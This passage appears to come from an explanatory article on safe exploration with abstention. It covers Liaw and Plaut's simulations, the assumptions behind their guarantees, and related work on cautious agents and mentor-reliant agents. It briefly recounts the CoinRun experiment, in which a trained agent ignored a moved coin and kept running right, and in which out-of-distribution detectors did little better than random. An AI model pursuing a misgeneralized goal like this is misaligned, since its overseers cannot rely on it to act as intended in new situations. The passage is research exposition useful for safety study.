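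The difference comes from the most extreme inputs. In 500,000 draws, the largest distance is typically about 11 for the Gaussian distribution and several hundred thousand for the Cauchy. Committing once on that largest Cauchy input loses more than the roughly 140,000 that always abstaining would lose over the whole run.

These simulations show that the first theorem describes a practical problem, not just a mathematical oddity. They are weaker evidence about real systems, because the simulated rewards satisfied every assumption of the proof. Liaw and Plaut present the simulations as an aid to intuition. They left out other risk-sensitive algorithms because they found none that allowed a fair comparison.

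### Where the assumptions may fail

The firm has to know *L*. If it assumes 1 and the true value is 10, a job at the edge of the region could lose 138 instead of 13.8. As in the reactor example, the guarantee also fails if the risk jumps between similar cases.

The algorithm makes little use of smoothness even when it holds. In the example, 13 jobs at distance 5 with an average reward of −4 would be enough to rule out every bin between distances 4 and 6 on the same side, for a total loss of 52. The published algorithm tests these 200 bins separately and loses about 6,000 if jobs arrive in all of them. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing results between neighbouring bins and expanding the region around bins that prove profitable. Nobody appears to have published such an extension yet.

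Because abstaining provides no information, certification is permanent. If the firm buys a crane that makes large jobs profitable, it will keep declining them and so get no new results to correct the old average. The proof rules out such changes by assuming a fixed reward function.

The distance from 0 must also be a good guide to where the policy is reliable. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and kept running to the right. They tried several ways for the agent to detect unfamiliar situations and ask for help, but some of the more sophisticated detectors did no better than asking at random, possibly because moving one small object is a subtler change than they usually have to detect. A trusted region based on such a detector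 would include jobs that belong outside it.

Finally, abstaining must earn exactly 0 on every input. If abstaining has a known fixed cost, such as 0.3 per declined job for an idle crew, the firm can add 0.3 to every reward and proceed as before. *Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (Yang et al., 2026) studies abstention with a fixed regret or a guaranteed reward, though not with unbounded losses. A cost that varies unpredictably is harder to handle, for example if some clients never come back after a refusal.

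Stopping may no longer be harmless once work has begun, as with the drone. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether language-model agents abstain when they should, points out that the reason to abstain may become clear only after the agent has started using its tools. Liaw and Plaut's model doesn't include such cases, because the firm sees everything relevant before it decides and each job is separate.

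Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) argue in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that an agent cannot guarantee safety on its own in fully general environments. They cite an earlier proof that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, theirs avoids unprecedented situations and relies on a mentor, but it is cautious because it allows for a very large negative reward, even though real rewards are between 0 and 1. Their claim about general environments does not contradict Liaw and Plaut, whose agent can always choose an action that is harmless on every input and does not affect later inputs, because a general environment may have no such action.
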